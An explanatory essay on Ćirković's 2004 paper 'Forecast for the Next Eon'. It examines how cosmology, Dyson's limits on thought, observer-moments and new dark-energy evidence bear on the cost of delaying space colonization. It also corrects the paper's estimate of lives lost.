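# Ćirković's "Forecast for the Next Eon": cosmology and the cost of delaying space colonization

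## The paper and the physical limits on thought in the far future

*Forecast for the Next Eon* is a 2004 paper on cosmology and the long-term future of intelligent life, published in *Foundations of Physics* by Milan M. Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade. Ćirković argues that the fate of the universe matters to what a civilization should do now, at least if it wants as much conscious experience as possible over its whole history. People usually assume that it doesn't matter, because the universe will take so long to run down. But stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and burnt fuel can no longer support any thinking. A civilization therefore loses some of its potential for conscious experience with every year it delays colonizing space, and Ćirković estimates how many human lives are lost through a century's delay.

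The text went through three versions. A short article, *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in September 2002. Ćirković posted a longer preprint under the present title that November, and the journal version (volume 34, pages 239–261) followed in 2004. The short article is mostly about humanity, while the preprint extends the argument to any intelligent community. The preprint also presents as an explicit conjecture the idea that advanced civilizations try to maximize their total experience, which the article had treated as merely plausible. The 2004 version adds a note in the abstract that the estimate of the loss rests on "a greatly simplified model". It also adds references to the first results from the WMAP satellite, a 2003 study of how cosmic structure will evolve as expansion accelerates, and "Astronomical Waste",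 an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the cost of delay. The equations and numbers below come from the preprint.

Ćirković's argument depends on a limit to how much thinking a given stock of energy can support. If a civilization could think forever on a small stock, it would matter much less that most stars burn out unused. Physicists had been arguing about this limit for some time.

### The forecast

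Physical eschatology is the young branch of astrophysics that works out the future of stars, galaxies and the universe from known physics. When Freeman Dyson looked for earlier papers on the end of the universe for *Time Without End* (1979), he found only a handful, and he complained of their "apologetic or jocular style". By 2002 there was enough literature for Ćirković to compile an annotated bibliography, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*.

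Ćirković relies on a sequence of events that begins when stars stop forming and burning nuclear fuel. Dyson estimated that even the longest-lived small stars will use up their hydrogen and cool within about 10^14 years. That leaves white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes. Close encounters between stars will strip away their planets in roughly 10^15 years, and by 10^19 years most stars will have escaped from their galaxies and the rest will have fallen into central black holes.

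The fate of the remnants then depends on whether protons are stable. Ćirković expects protons to decay and the remnants to gradually disappear as a result. Dyson assumed for simplicity that protons are stable, in which case ordinary matter turns into iron after some 10^1500 years. Black holes also disappear, because they lose mass through Hawking radiation, a faint thermal glow. One with the mass of the sun lasts about 10^64 years. Ćirković's sequence ends with almost nothing except extremely stretched-out light and a few electrons and positrons too far apart ever to meet.

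The early part of this timetable matters most for the argument about delay. Stars are currently the main cause of the loss of free energy, which is energy that can still do work, including computation.

### Dyson's case for unlimited thought

Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wanted to know whether life could go on forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. His answer assumes that consciousness depends only on structure, so that life could move into whatever material suits a cold environment. If consciousness required particular molecules, life would need warmth and liquid water, and would end when its fuel ran out. Dyson called his assumption a working hypothesis and attributed it to his own optimism.

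From there Dyson proposed a scaling law, the biological scaling hypothesis. It concerns a copy of a living creature, made quantum state by quantum state, in which every energy is multiplied by some fraction λ. The temperature of the copy's surroundings is multiplied by λ too. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive and feels exactly like the original, except that all its functions run at λ times the speed. The argument for this is that in quantum mechanics a system's energies set the speed at which it changes. No experiment can test the hypothesis at present, as Dyson admitted. It compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, so it doesn't describe what happens when a lizard gets cold.

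If the hypothesis holds, clock time is the wrong measure of how much life a creature has had. A creature at half the temperature has half as many thoughts per hour. Dyson therefore defined subjective time as the integral of the creature's temperature θ:

u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′, taken from 0 to t

The constant f is 1/(300 kelvin-seconds), so one unit of u is one "moment of consciousness", which lasts about a second for a human at 300 K.

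Dyson then estimated Q, the entropy, in bits, that a creature produces per moment of consciousness. A human gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, so one second's heat carries 200/300, or about 0.67, joules per kelvin of entropy. One bit of entropy is k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing gives 7 × 10^22 bits, which Dyson rounds to 10^23. This figure includes the heat of the whole body. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, their 2000 reply to Dyson, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman pointed out that much of this heat has nothing to do with awareness.

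The power a creature uses follows directly. Moments pass at a rate of fθ per second, each moment produces Q bits of entropy, and each bit carries off heat of about kθ. Multiplying these gives

power = k f Q θ²

Dyson's argument depends on power use scaling with the square of temperature. A creature that halves its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

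Suppose a civilization lets its temperature fall over time as t^-p. Its total experience is proportional to the integral of t^-p, which grows without limit if p ≤ 1. Its total energy use is proportional to the integral of t^-2p, which stays finite if p > 1/2. A finite stock of energy would therefore be enough for infinite experience if 1/2 < p ≤ 1, the condition Katherine Freese and William Kinney give in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. With p = 3/4, for example, total experience grows forever as t^(1/4), while the energy still needed after time t shrinks as t^(-1/2).

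Dyson saw that this argument was incomplete, because the creature also has to get rid of its waste heat. He proved that a radiator containing N electrons cannot emit more power than an amount proportional to Nθ³, while the heat produced falls only as θ². Below a certain temperature, which Dyson put at (Q/N) × 10^-12 K, a creature makes heat faster than it can shed it. For the human species he took Q = 10^33 and N = 10^42, the number of electrons in the biosphere, which gives a minimum of 10^-21 K. A society that cannot cool any further must keep using at least a minimum amount of power, so it eventually runs out of energy.

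Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society is awake for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator runs continuously. If g shrinks in proportion to the temperature, total experience is proportional to the integral of t^-2p and total energy to the integral of t^-3p. Experience is then infinite and energy finite for p between 1/3 and 1/2, and Dyson chose 3/8 as an example. Dyson estimated that keeping a society as complex as present-day humanity going forever would take about 6 × 10^30 joules. Dyson compared this to eight hours of sunlight, but the sun actually emits that much energy in between four and five hours.

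If Dyson is right, there isn't much hurry to colonize space. A civilization that let most of its stars burn out would end up smaller or simpler than it might have been, since the energy it needs is proportional to Q, but its experience would still go on forever.

### What a cosmological constant changes

Dyson's strategy works only if the universe keeps getting colder forever. In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant (Λ), a constant energy density of empty space that makes up about 70% of the universe's total energy density. Ćirković draws two consequences from this constant.

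One is an event horizon, a distance beyond which no signal sent now can ever arrive. Ćirković gives its size as

R = (c/H₀) Ω_Λ^(-1/2) ≈ 3.6 × 10^9 h^-1 parsecs

Here c is the speed of light, H₀ is the Hubble constant (the present expansion rate), h is the same constant in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec, and Ω_Λ ≈ 0.7 is the cosmological constant's share of the energy density. For h = 0.7, the distance is about 17 billion light years. Many galaxies visible through telescopes are already farther away than this, and we see them by light that left them long ago. According to Tamara Davis in *The Expanding Universe* (2026), galaxies at this distance have a redshift of about 1.8, which means their light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

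The horizon limits how much energy anyone can ever collect. Krauss and Starkman calculated how quickly the rest of the universe becomes unreachable, assuming the local supercluster of galaxies holds together. Every 150 billion years, light from outside the supercluster stretches by another factor of 5,000. After a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from outside would have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide.

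The other consequence is a temperature floor. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977 that an exponentially expanding universe contains faint thermal radiation associated with its event horizon. Its temperature is

T_Λ = (ħc/k) √(Λ/12π²) ≈ 3.3 × 10^-30 h K

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With h = 0.7 this is about 2 × 10^-30 K. It's a very low temperature, a billion times below the minimum that waste heat would impose on a humanity that never slept. Still, nothing can cool below it without a refrigerator, and a refrigerator uses up free energy. Nor can anyone live off the radiation. Krauss and Starkman note that cooling a body below the background costs more free energy than one gets back by letting it warm up again.

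Hibernation no longer helps either. Once the temperature has settled at a fixed value θ, total experience is fθ times the total time awake, and total energy is kfQθ² times the same total. Dividing one by the other gives

energy = kQθ × experience

However a society spreads out its waking hours, infinite experience now costs infinite energy.

The same limit follows from the physics of computation, without any appeal to Dyson's scaling hypothesis. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it forces both into one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature the charge is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A civilization with free energy E can therefore process at most

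I = E / (kT ln 2) bits

if every bit it processes has to pay the charge. The event horizon keeps E finite and the temperature floor keeps T above zero, so I is finite too. It is also proportional to E, which is what gives Ćirković his argument. In Dyson's universe wasted starlight still leaves an infinite amount of experience, whereas here each wasted joule comes off a finite total.

The formula does suggest that it may be better to wait before using energy, as long as someone gathers the fuel before the stars burn it. With one joule, a computer could process about 10^30 times as many bits at the temperature floor as at 2.73 K, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation.

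### How large is the limit?

In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Marina Radujkov apply this formula to two cases. In the first, a civilization becomes very advanced soon and computes at 2.73 K, with ordinary matter as its only fuel. Converting one solar mass entirely into energy would allow about 7 × 10^69 bits, which they multiply by an efficiency q. They suggest that q might optimistically exceed 0.5. That is very optimistic, because hydrogen fusion releases only about 0.7% of the mass as energy. A civilization that ran on fusion alone would get around 5 × 10^67 bits per solar mass.

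Ćirković and Radujkov's other case is the far future, where computers run at the temperature floor. If the background radiation cooled only through expansion, it would reach the floor in about 1,140 billion years. They think the wait is many orders of magnitude longer, because decaying matter and evaporating black holes will keep adding photons. They only sketch this case, and their general formula for it has an extra unit of time, so it does not give a number of bits. Putting the floor temperature directly into E/(kT ln 2) gives about 10^100 bits per solar mass at perfect efficiency.

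Both figures assume that computers must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy at every logical step, but a computer that never erases anything, and runs slowly enough for each step to be reversible, can in principle use much less. Ćirković and Radujkov leave this possibility aside and describe that choice as conservative. If reversible computing could go on forever, however, there would be no upper limit on computation.

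### Krauss and Starkman against Dyson

Krauss and Starkman argue that thought cannot continue forever in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant. They reason that a civilization can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite. To learn anything new, it must eventually erase something old, which uses energy. A mind that never erased anything could continue, but only by "eternal reshuffling of the same data", which they do not count as life.

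They also make a more general argument from quantum mechanics. A computer that gives off heat ends each step in a lower energy state than the one it started in. Infinitely many steps would require infinitely many energy states, each lower than the last, and no finite system has that many.

They object that hibernation requires an alarm clock. The clock uses power and produces heat, so it has its own minimum working temperature. A clock with a finite number of parts will also eventually break, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

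Dyson enjoyed the attack, and in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) he reported that after two years of argument by e-mail, neither side had defeated the other. He proposed that each was right about a different kind of life. Digital life stores information in discrete states separated by fixed energy gaps. When the temperature falls far below the gap, nothing can change and the system is dead, as Krauss and Starkman said. Analog life need not have a gap. Dyson's example was the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel, a creature made of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. As such a cloud cools, it spreads out, and the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size.

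This is a good answer to the argument about energy states. But Dyson's essay doesn't solve the problem of the broken alarm clock, and the cloud would not help much in a universe with a cosmological constant. The cloud needs a falling temperature and unlimited room to spread, but such a universe has a minimum temperature and an event horizon. Dyson seems to have accepted this. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective, cites a 2004 text of his as saying that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues.

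Freese and Kinney drew a similar distinction. They agree that life must end if there is a true cosmological constant, and they accept the argument about running out of energy states. They then consider models in which the energy driving the acceleration thins out over time. In many of these, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature keeps falling, so new low-energy states keep becoming available and Dyson's strategy works again. They admit that their answer to Krauss and Starkman on this point is speculative. Even in these models, memory would stay finite, so a civilization might last forever but no individual could. Ćirković's calculation assumes a true cosmological constant, which is still the standard assumption, although observations may revise it.

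## Counting observer-moments, and how a discovery in cosmology could change policy

A finite limit on thought makes delay harmful only if a civilization wants more of something that energy can produce. Ćirković suggests that it wants more observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience.

Observer-moments are a better unit than people over cosmic time, because nobody knows how long future people will live or how fast they will think. If humanity became immortal and stopped having children, a count of people would never rise again, while a count of observer-moments would keep rising through billions of years of further experience. Counting moments also works for Dyson's slow, cold creatures, which have fewer of them per year.

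The observer-moment is a unit from Bostrom's work on the doomsday argument, an estimate of how long humanity will last based on where people now alive fall in the order of all human births. In such arguments, each observer counts as a random draw from all observers. But observers differ in how long they live and how much of that time they spend awake, so Bostrom proposed drawing moments instead. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all observer-moments, past, present and future.

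Nobody has settled which beings count as observers, for example whether chimpanzees do, or computer programs that reason but may feel nothing. Ćirković admits in his notes that this problem is open, but he assumes that someone will solve it and that every possible history therefore contains a definite number of observer-moments.

### The conjecture and the tally

Ćirković's conjecture is that an intelligent community "tends to maximize its total number of observer-moments, ceteris paribus", or other things equal. He calls it highly uncertain and offers it as a working hypothesis. It doesn't have to be the community's only goal. He writes the total, or tally, as

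Θ = ∫ N(t) ⟨σ(t)⟩ dt, taken from t_min to t_max

Here N(t) is the number of observers alive at cosmic time t, and ⟨σ(t)⟩ is the average number of observer-moments each of them has per unit of time. The civilization begins at t_min and ends at t_max, which may be infinite. If today's eight billion people are awake for sixteen hours a day and have one observer-moment per waking second, each person has about 21 million observer-moments a year, and humanity as a whole has about 1.7 × 10^17.

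Cosmology limits the two dates. A civilization cannot begin before stars have made enough heavy elements for life, and it cannot outlast the universe. Cosmology also limits N(t), because observers need energy, and the energy within reach depends on how matter has clumped into stars, galaxies and clusters. Ćirković gives the maximum number of observers as

N_max(t) ∝ q ∫∫ ρ dV dt

where ρ is the density of the relevant energy, V is the volume the civilization exploits, and q is its efficiency, which is less than 1. The time integral runs from t_min to t.

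This second formula can't be right. It adds up energy from the civilization's beginning, so it implies that a society with a steady power supply could support an ever-growing population. The number of observers alive at any time depends on the power available at that time, while accumulated energy limits the number of observer-moments so far. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about delay, which needs only a limit on the total number of observer-moments.

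An infinite t_max does not guarantee an infinite tally either. Ćirković assumes only that ⟨σ⟩ rises or falls more slowly than an exponential. If the population stays constant and ⟨σ⟩ falls as 1/t², this condition holds, but the tally is finite. The tally for Dyson's cooling civilization is infinite because its rate of thought falls no faster than 1/t.

### Is the tally a sensible goal?

Ćirković writes that the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption provides a way to compare the success of different civilizations. It doesn't, because it is a rule about what to believe. For example, someone who wakes up in France with amnesia should bet on being in Paris rather than in any particular village, because more people live in Paris, but that doesn't show whether Paris ought to grow.

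Ćirković also argues that a civilization needs a large number of observer-moments to achieve or create anything else it might want. It certainly needs some, but it is hard to see why a civilization that wants great music, for example, would need as many composers as physics allows. Almost any large project does need free energy, so even a civilization that did not care about the number of observer-moments would have reason to regret that stars were burning unused. This need for energy would have been a safer premise than the conjecture, although Ćirković would then have had to state the loss in joules instead of lives.

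It is also unclear whether the conjecture is a prediction or a recommendation. "Tends to" sounds like a prediction, but Ćirković also writes the conjecture as δΘ = 0, the standard condition for a maximum (a minimum satisfies it too), and says that this equation "describes the desired future". His summary warns that humanity may lose a great deal by being too cautious about colonizing space. The conjecture needs evidence about how civilizations behave if it is a prediction, and an argument about what is valuable if it is a recommendation. The one civilization we know gives the prediction little support, since birth rates have fallen in most countries as they grew richer.

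People disagree on that question. The conjecture is closest to the total view in ethics, on which the best future is the one with the most welfare overall. Someone who holds this view would still want to know what the moments are like, because the tally counts a second of agony and a second of delight equally. If average welfare is what matters, increasing the population a thousandfold at the same level of happiness achieves nothing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for some particular person, so the delay did not harm the people who might have lived on the energy of a star that burned out, because they will never exist.

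Both alternatives have well-known problems. If everyone alive is in agony, adding people in slightly less agony raises the average, so it is an improvement on the average view. A strict person-affecting view permits us to leave a ruined planet to people who would not otherwise have been born. Still, anyone who accepts one of these views has no reason to adopt Θ as a goal, and Ćirković doesn't argue against either.

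### Ćirković against expansion

Ćirković later came to doubt that advanced civilizations expand at all. His *Against the Empire* (2008) compares an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars and keeps increasing its number of observers or observer-moments, with a "city-state", which stays close to its home star and concentrates on using its resources well. He thinks real civilizations are much more like city-states. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which he wrote with Robert Bradbury soon after the *Forecast*, already leaned toward this view.

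He calls the belief that a successful civilization will probably colonize the galaxy an "unsupported dogma". His main argument is that natural selection gave living things the urge to spread, which he expects to fade once minds no longer reproduce biologically. He also thinks a city-state could manage without other stars, since he estimates that the gravitational field of a stellar remnant holds at least ten times the energy that fusion yields. This is true of neutron stars and black holes, but a white dwarf's gravity holds far less energy than fusion releases. He also objects to empires on moral and political grounds, because colonists would damage alien ecosystems and rulers could turn the forces that hold an empire together against its own citizens.

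This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. A city-state might get a hundred times as much energy from its own star as fusion provides, but it would leave the energy of at least a hundred billion other stars in the galaxy unused, so it does not maximize Θ. If most advanced civilizations are city-states, the conjecture is false as a prediction. It might still hold as a recommendation, but then the moral objections to empires count against it.

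A better case for predicting expansion came from a reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. When the site summarized *Against the Empire* in 2008, the reader objected that a single expanding civilization would take over the galaxy. Expanding civilizations could then have most of the observer-moments even if hardly any civilization wanted to expand. But astronomers see no such civilization, which is one of Ćirković's reasons for thinking that empires are rare.

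### A civilization that thought it had forever

But if a civilization does want to maximize its number of observer-moments, what it should do next depends on its cosmology. Ćirković illustrates this with a story.

Astronomers in another universe discover that space is expanding and find the afterglow of its hot beginning. They conclude that their universe contains only ordinary matter and will expand forever. Most also think there are infinitely many galaxies. Their equivalent of Dyson works out that life can go on forever by drawing energy from larger and larger volumes. Some speculate that slight differences in the expansion rate between directions will supply still more. Believing they have endless time, people devote themselves to art, personal development and the quality of life, and nobody sees colonizing space as urgent.

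Then two teams measure the distances of distant objects of known brightness and find that a cosmological constant makes up 90% of the universe's energy density. This means the universe has an event horizon and a minimum temperature. The civilization also can't count on extra energy from uneven expansion, because accelerating expansion smooths out the differences. Life can still last a very long time, but only if the civilization starts collecting energy early. Ćirković expects spending on interstellar travel to rise suddenly.

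Suppose, for example, that the civilization has 1,000 units of fuel, and one unit currently supports one moment. In a universe that cools forever, it can let its temperature halve from each age to the next and spend half its remaining fuel in each age. The first age uses 500 units and yields 500 moments. The second uses only 250 units but also yields 500 moments, because each moment now needs half as much fuel. Every later age yields another 500, so the total is infinite. If the civilization delays until 100 units have burned away, each age yields 450 moments, and the total is still infinite.

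Now suppose the temperature has reached its floor, where every moment uses one unit. The civilization gets 1,000 moments without the delay and 900 with it.

The civilization was arguably too relaxed about delay even before the discovery. After the delay, every age has 10% fewer observer-moments than it could have had. This loss disappears only if one treats all infinite totals as equal. Someone who compares the histories with and without the delay age by age will think the delay was a mistake in either universe.

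### The steady-state version

Ćirković also imagines a civilization that believes in the steady-state theory, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in the late 1940s. In this theory the universe looks the same at all times, because new matter slowly appears as old galaxies move apart. The theory was popular for decades, partly because, as Davis explains, early measurements of the expansion implied that a universe with a beginning would be younger than the Earth's rocks. The discovery of the cosmic background radiation in the 1960s discredited it. In Ćirković's scenario, radio astronomy develops several decades late, so the theory survives.

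A steady-state universe never runs out of fuel, so the number of observer-moments is infinite. Ćirković even expects the number of observers to grow without limit. That is true only if one counts colonists who have drifted out of contact, because this universe also has an event horizon and the same amount of new matter appears inside it every year.

When this civilization discovers that its universe has a cosmological constant and is not in a steady state, its picture of the expansion hardly changes. Astronomers describe the change in the expansion rate with the deceleration parameter, which is negative when expansion accelerates. It equals −1 in a steady-state universe. With a cosmological constant it equals Ω_m/2 − Ω_Λ, where Ω_m is matter's share of the energy density. In the story's universe, this comes to −0.85. The two values are difficult to tell apart, even though only the steady-state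 universe has endless fuel.

### Is dark energy really constant?

Ćirković saw the 1990s discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating as a milder version of his story, and warned that later observations might overturn that finding too. Since 2024 there have been signs that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, is changing.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant always has w = −1. To test for change, they usually fit the formula

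w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Much of the new evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. Astronomers use it to map millions of galaxies, and a characteristic spacing between the galaxies gives them a ruler for cosmic distances. In 2025 the DESI team combined this map with the cosmic background radiation and with exploding stars from another project, the Dark Energy Survey. The result differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2σ, and the best fit had dark energy growing weaker.

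The evidence that dark energy is changing has weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, explain that better supernova data have reduced its significance to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5σ. They equate 3.2σ with odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two large samples into a set of 2,884 supernovae. Combined with the other data, this set gave 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the method, and a Bayesian comparison showed only a weak preference for change. The full six years of Dark Energy Survey data alone give 2.2σ, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026).

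Galaxies, supernovae and the background radiation each fit a cosmological constant well on their own, but they then imply different amounts of matter. Either dark energy is changing or at least one of the measurements contains an undiscovered error. Supernovae are the hardest of the three to calibrate, but *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a preference of about 3σ for changing dark energy even without them, using only DESI and the background radiation. However, the best fit requires dark energy to have become denser for a time before it began to thin out, which the simplest theories do not allow.

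Lahav and Shah's verdict is "Not Proven", an option in Scottish courts until recently. Others are more certain. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" by the DESI result, while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it. The European space telescope Euclid should help, but the data cosmologists need are due in June 2027, according to Aussel's *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (2026). Lahav and Shah think three years of supernovae from the new Rubin Observatory could settle the matter, if the best-fit values stay about the same.

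### What a change would do to the tally

Much depends on how far dark energy weakens. It might thin out slowly enough for the expansion to accelerate forever, as in the models where Freese and Kinney thought Dyson's strategy could work. *Asymptotic Observables and the Swampland* (2021) points out that building ever more complex instruments in such a universe would require using the horizon's own faint radiation, and that it isn't clear this is possible.

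Dark energy might also level off at a small positive value, a possibility that *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) considers. The limits would then loosen but not disappear. At a hundredth of today's dark energy density, the horizon would be ten times as far away and the temperature floor a tenth as high.

If the acceleration stopped and expansion continued, there would be no event horizon and no floor. Lahav and Shah extend a typical fit into the future and find that matter dominates again in about 6 billion years, after which the expansion rate declines towards zero. Dyson designed his strategy for a universe like that. But cosmologists chose the formula for w to describe the past. By the time the universe has doubled in size, this fit gives w = +0.1, and no observation supports extending it that far.

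Recollapse would be much worse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, explain the apparent weakening with a very light particle and a negative cosmological constant. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years, at 1.7 times its present size, and collapses completely about 20 billion years from now. That would set a firm upper limit on t_max, reached while the smallest stars still had nearly all their hydrogen. The background radiation would never get colder than about 1.6 K, so a civilization could not save its energy for a colder age.

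*Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found a 93.8% preference for a future that could end in collapse, but only within one model. Both papers predate the revised supernova data, and Lahav and Shah say that current observations do not favour recollapse.

A civilization that cares only about its total number of observer-moments has no reason to put off colonization because of uncertainty about dark energy, since letting stars burn unused adds no observer-moments in any of these futures. The number lost by delaying does depend on dark energy, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

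## How the paper calculates the loss from a century's delay

Ćirković estimates the loss for the Local Supercluster, the region that contains the Milky Way and the galaxy groups and clusters around the Virgo cluster. He supposes that humanity will one day colonize all of it and use its energy for computation. Until then, the starlight goes unused, and the loss is the computation it could have supported.

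The supercluster's stars give off several trillion times as much light as the Sun, which Ćirković rounds down to 10^12 times. The Sun's power is 3.8 × 10^26 watts and a century lasts 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so in a century these stars release about 1.2 × 10^48 joules. He assumes that the computers run at the present background temperature of 2.73 K, where erasing one bit costs at least kT ln 2, or 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing the energy by this cost gives 4.6 × 10^70 bits, which he rounds to 5 × 10^70. For other values,

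ΔI = 5 × 10^70 × q × (L / 10^12 L_Sun) × (Δt / 100 years) × (2.73 K / T) bits

where L is the luminosity of the region, Δt is the delay, T is the temperature of the computers and q is the fraction of the free energy that they turn into useful work.

He sets q to 0.1, which leaves 5 × 10^69 bits. He then divides this by 10^23 bits, Dyson's figure for a human, and gets 5 × 10^46 "potentially viable human lifetimes lost" through a century's delay.

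### Seconds, not lifetimes

The paper does the arithmetic correctly but counts seconds of human experience as whole lives. Dyson's Q is the number of bits a human produces per moment of consciousness, which lasts about a second, so dividing bits by Q gives seconds of experience. A life of 80 years contains 2.5 × 10^9 seconds. The loss is therefore about 2 × 10^37 lives, and the published number is 2.5 billion times too high.

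The calculation must contain an error, because it leaves far too little energy for each life. A tenth of the century's starlight is 1.2 × 10^47 joules, or about 2.4 joules for each of the 5 × 10^46 lives. A living human gives off 200 joules every second. If Dyson's scaling hypothesis holds, thinking at 2.73 K takes about 1/110 of the energy it takes at body temperature, but 80 years of it would still take about 4.6 billion joules.

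The mistake may have arisen because Dyson calls Q the "complexity" of a creature. Ćirković treats Q as the amount of information in a human being, and compares it to program-size complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. On that reading, 5 × 10^46 would be the number of people whose descriptions a computer could write down once, not the number who could live.

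The easiest correction is to relabel the figure as observer-moments, Ćirković's own unit, since 5 × 10^46 is a reasonable estimate of the number lost if each lasts a second. But the mistake was already in Ćirković's 2002 article and seems never to have been corrected in print. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to a critic of colonization, still gives the loss as about 10^46 human lives in preference to Bostrom's 10^38, although the corrected number of lives is lower than Bostrom's.

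The figure of 2 × 10^37 lives assumes minds running at 2.73 K. Under Dyson's scaling hypothesis, such minds would run at about 1/110 of our speed, so 80 years of experience would take some 8,800 calendar years. The same energy would support about 2 × 10^35 lives at body temperature. That is still more than a trillion trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, so the loss is very large despite the mistake.

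### What the formula assumes

The formula multiplies the luminosity of the whole supercluster by the length of the delay, even though colonists would take a very long time to reach most of its stars. This is valid if colonization follows the same course whenever it begins. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would reach the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light years away, in roughly 100 million years. If they left a century later, they would arrive a century later, and every star there would have burned unused for one more century. Most of the loss therefore happens in the distant future, just before the colonists arrive.

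Ćirković defends this assumption by pointing out that colonization would be quick compared with the time matter in the supercluster takes to rearrange itself. He can treat the temperature as fixed for the same reason, since the background radiation cools by less than 1% in 100 million years.

He also assumes that humanity is the first technological civilization in the supercluster, citing the many writers who follow the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that intelligent life is rare. If others were already using some of the stars, our delay would not waste those stars' light. If colonists could reach only part of the supercluster, the loss would shrink to that part's share of the starlight.

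The temperature is a little optimistic. A computer at exactly 2.73 K could not get rid of its heat, because its surroundings would be just as warm. At twice that temperature, each bit takes twice as much energy, and the radiators are still enormous. A computer using a tenth of the Sun's output would need radiators with the surface area of a sphere more than fifty times as wide as Neptune's orbit. But doubling the temperature changes the result by a factor of only about two, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

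### A fourth type of civilization

In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev classified possible civilizations by the energy they use. A Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, a Type II that of a star, and a Type III that of a galaxy. Ćirković proposes a Type IV, which manages the energy of the largest gravitationally bound structure in which it arose. A structure is gravitationally bound if its gravity is strong enough that cosmic expansion will never pull it apart. He thinks that for a typical civilization this structure would be a supercluster.

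The 2002 article used the term "Type IV" only in passing, but the 2004 abstract includes the proposal. Ćirković regards the types as stages that a single civilization may pass through. A Type II civilization captures all the light of its star, and a Type IV civilization would capture all the light of its supercluster. It would stop there because the universe's accelerating expansion carries everything else away.

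Galántai (2004), in *Long Futures and Type IV Civilizations*, uses the same name for a civilization that manages the energy of an entire universe. He finds it curious that Kardashev left out this possibility, but he doubts that anyone could coordinate such a project when a reply might take a billion years. A cosmological constant makes managing a whole universe's energy impossible, because nobody can ever reach anything beyond the event horizon. Ćirković's definition is more useful, but he applies it to the wrong structure.

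### The supercluster will come apart

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which contains the Andromeda galaxy and some thirty smaller ones. Nagamine and Loeb (2003), in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, asked whether the Local Group will fall into the Virgo cluster. They started a computer simulation from the observed distribution of nearby galaxies and ran it 84 billion years into the future. The Local Group's own motion was towards Virgo, but the expansion of the universe carried the two apart much faster. Virgo will cross our event horizon in about 88 billion years.

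The simulation was coarse, with only eleven particles representing the Local Group, but a simpler calculation supports the result. Nagamine and Loeb find that matter around a cluster stays bound only if the average density within its distance from the cluster is now at least about 19 times the cosmic average. Hoffman, Lahav and colleagues (2007), in *The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure*, put the density of galaxies in the sphere around Virgo that reaches out to us at only about three times the average. The figure for the Local Group itself is about 260, so it will hold together. Hoffman and colleagues' simulation, which was detailed enough to follow the Milky Way and Andromeda separately, also showed the Local Group receding from Virgo.

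Ćirković has since accepted this. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković cite Nagamine and Loeb's result and expect the Local Group to be completely isolated in about 100 billion years.

By Ćirković's definition, a Type IV civilization from Earth would have only the Local Group. The Milky Way and Andromeda should eventually merge, leaving little more than a single galaxy as the largest bound structure, so Type IV will then be almost the same as Type III. The Local Group's luminosity is very roughly 10^11 Suns, most of it from these two galaxies. Using this luminosity in the formula reduces the loss tenfold, to 5 × 10^45 seconds or about 2 × 10^36 lives.

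But it isn't obvious that a civilization should confine itself to the region gravitationally bound to it. Ships at half the speed of light would reach Virgo tens of billions of years before it crossed the horizon. The colonists could then use energy from Virgo's stars until the fuel ran out, although they would eventually lose contact with everyone at home. Whether that matters depends on what the civilization wants. Sandberg and colleagues point out that distant colonies lose much of their value if the goal is knowledge that everyone shares, but keep it if the goal is happiness wherever it occurs. Maximizing the tally of observer-moments is a goal of the second kind, because a moment in Virgo counts as much as a moment here.

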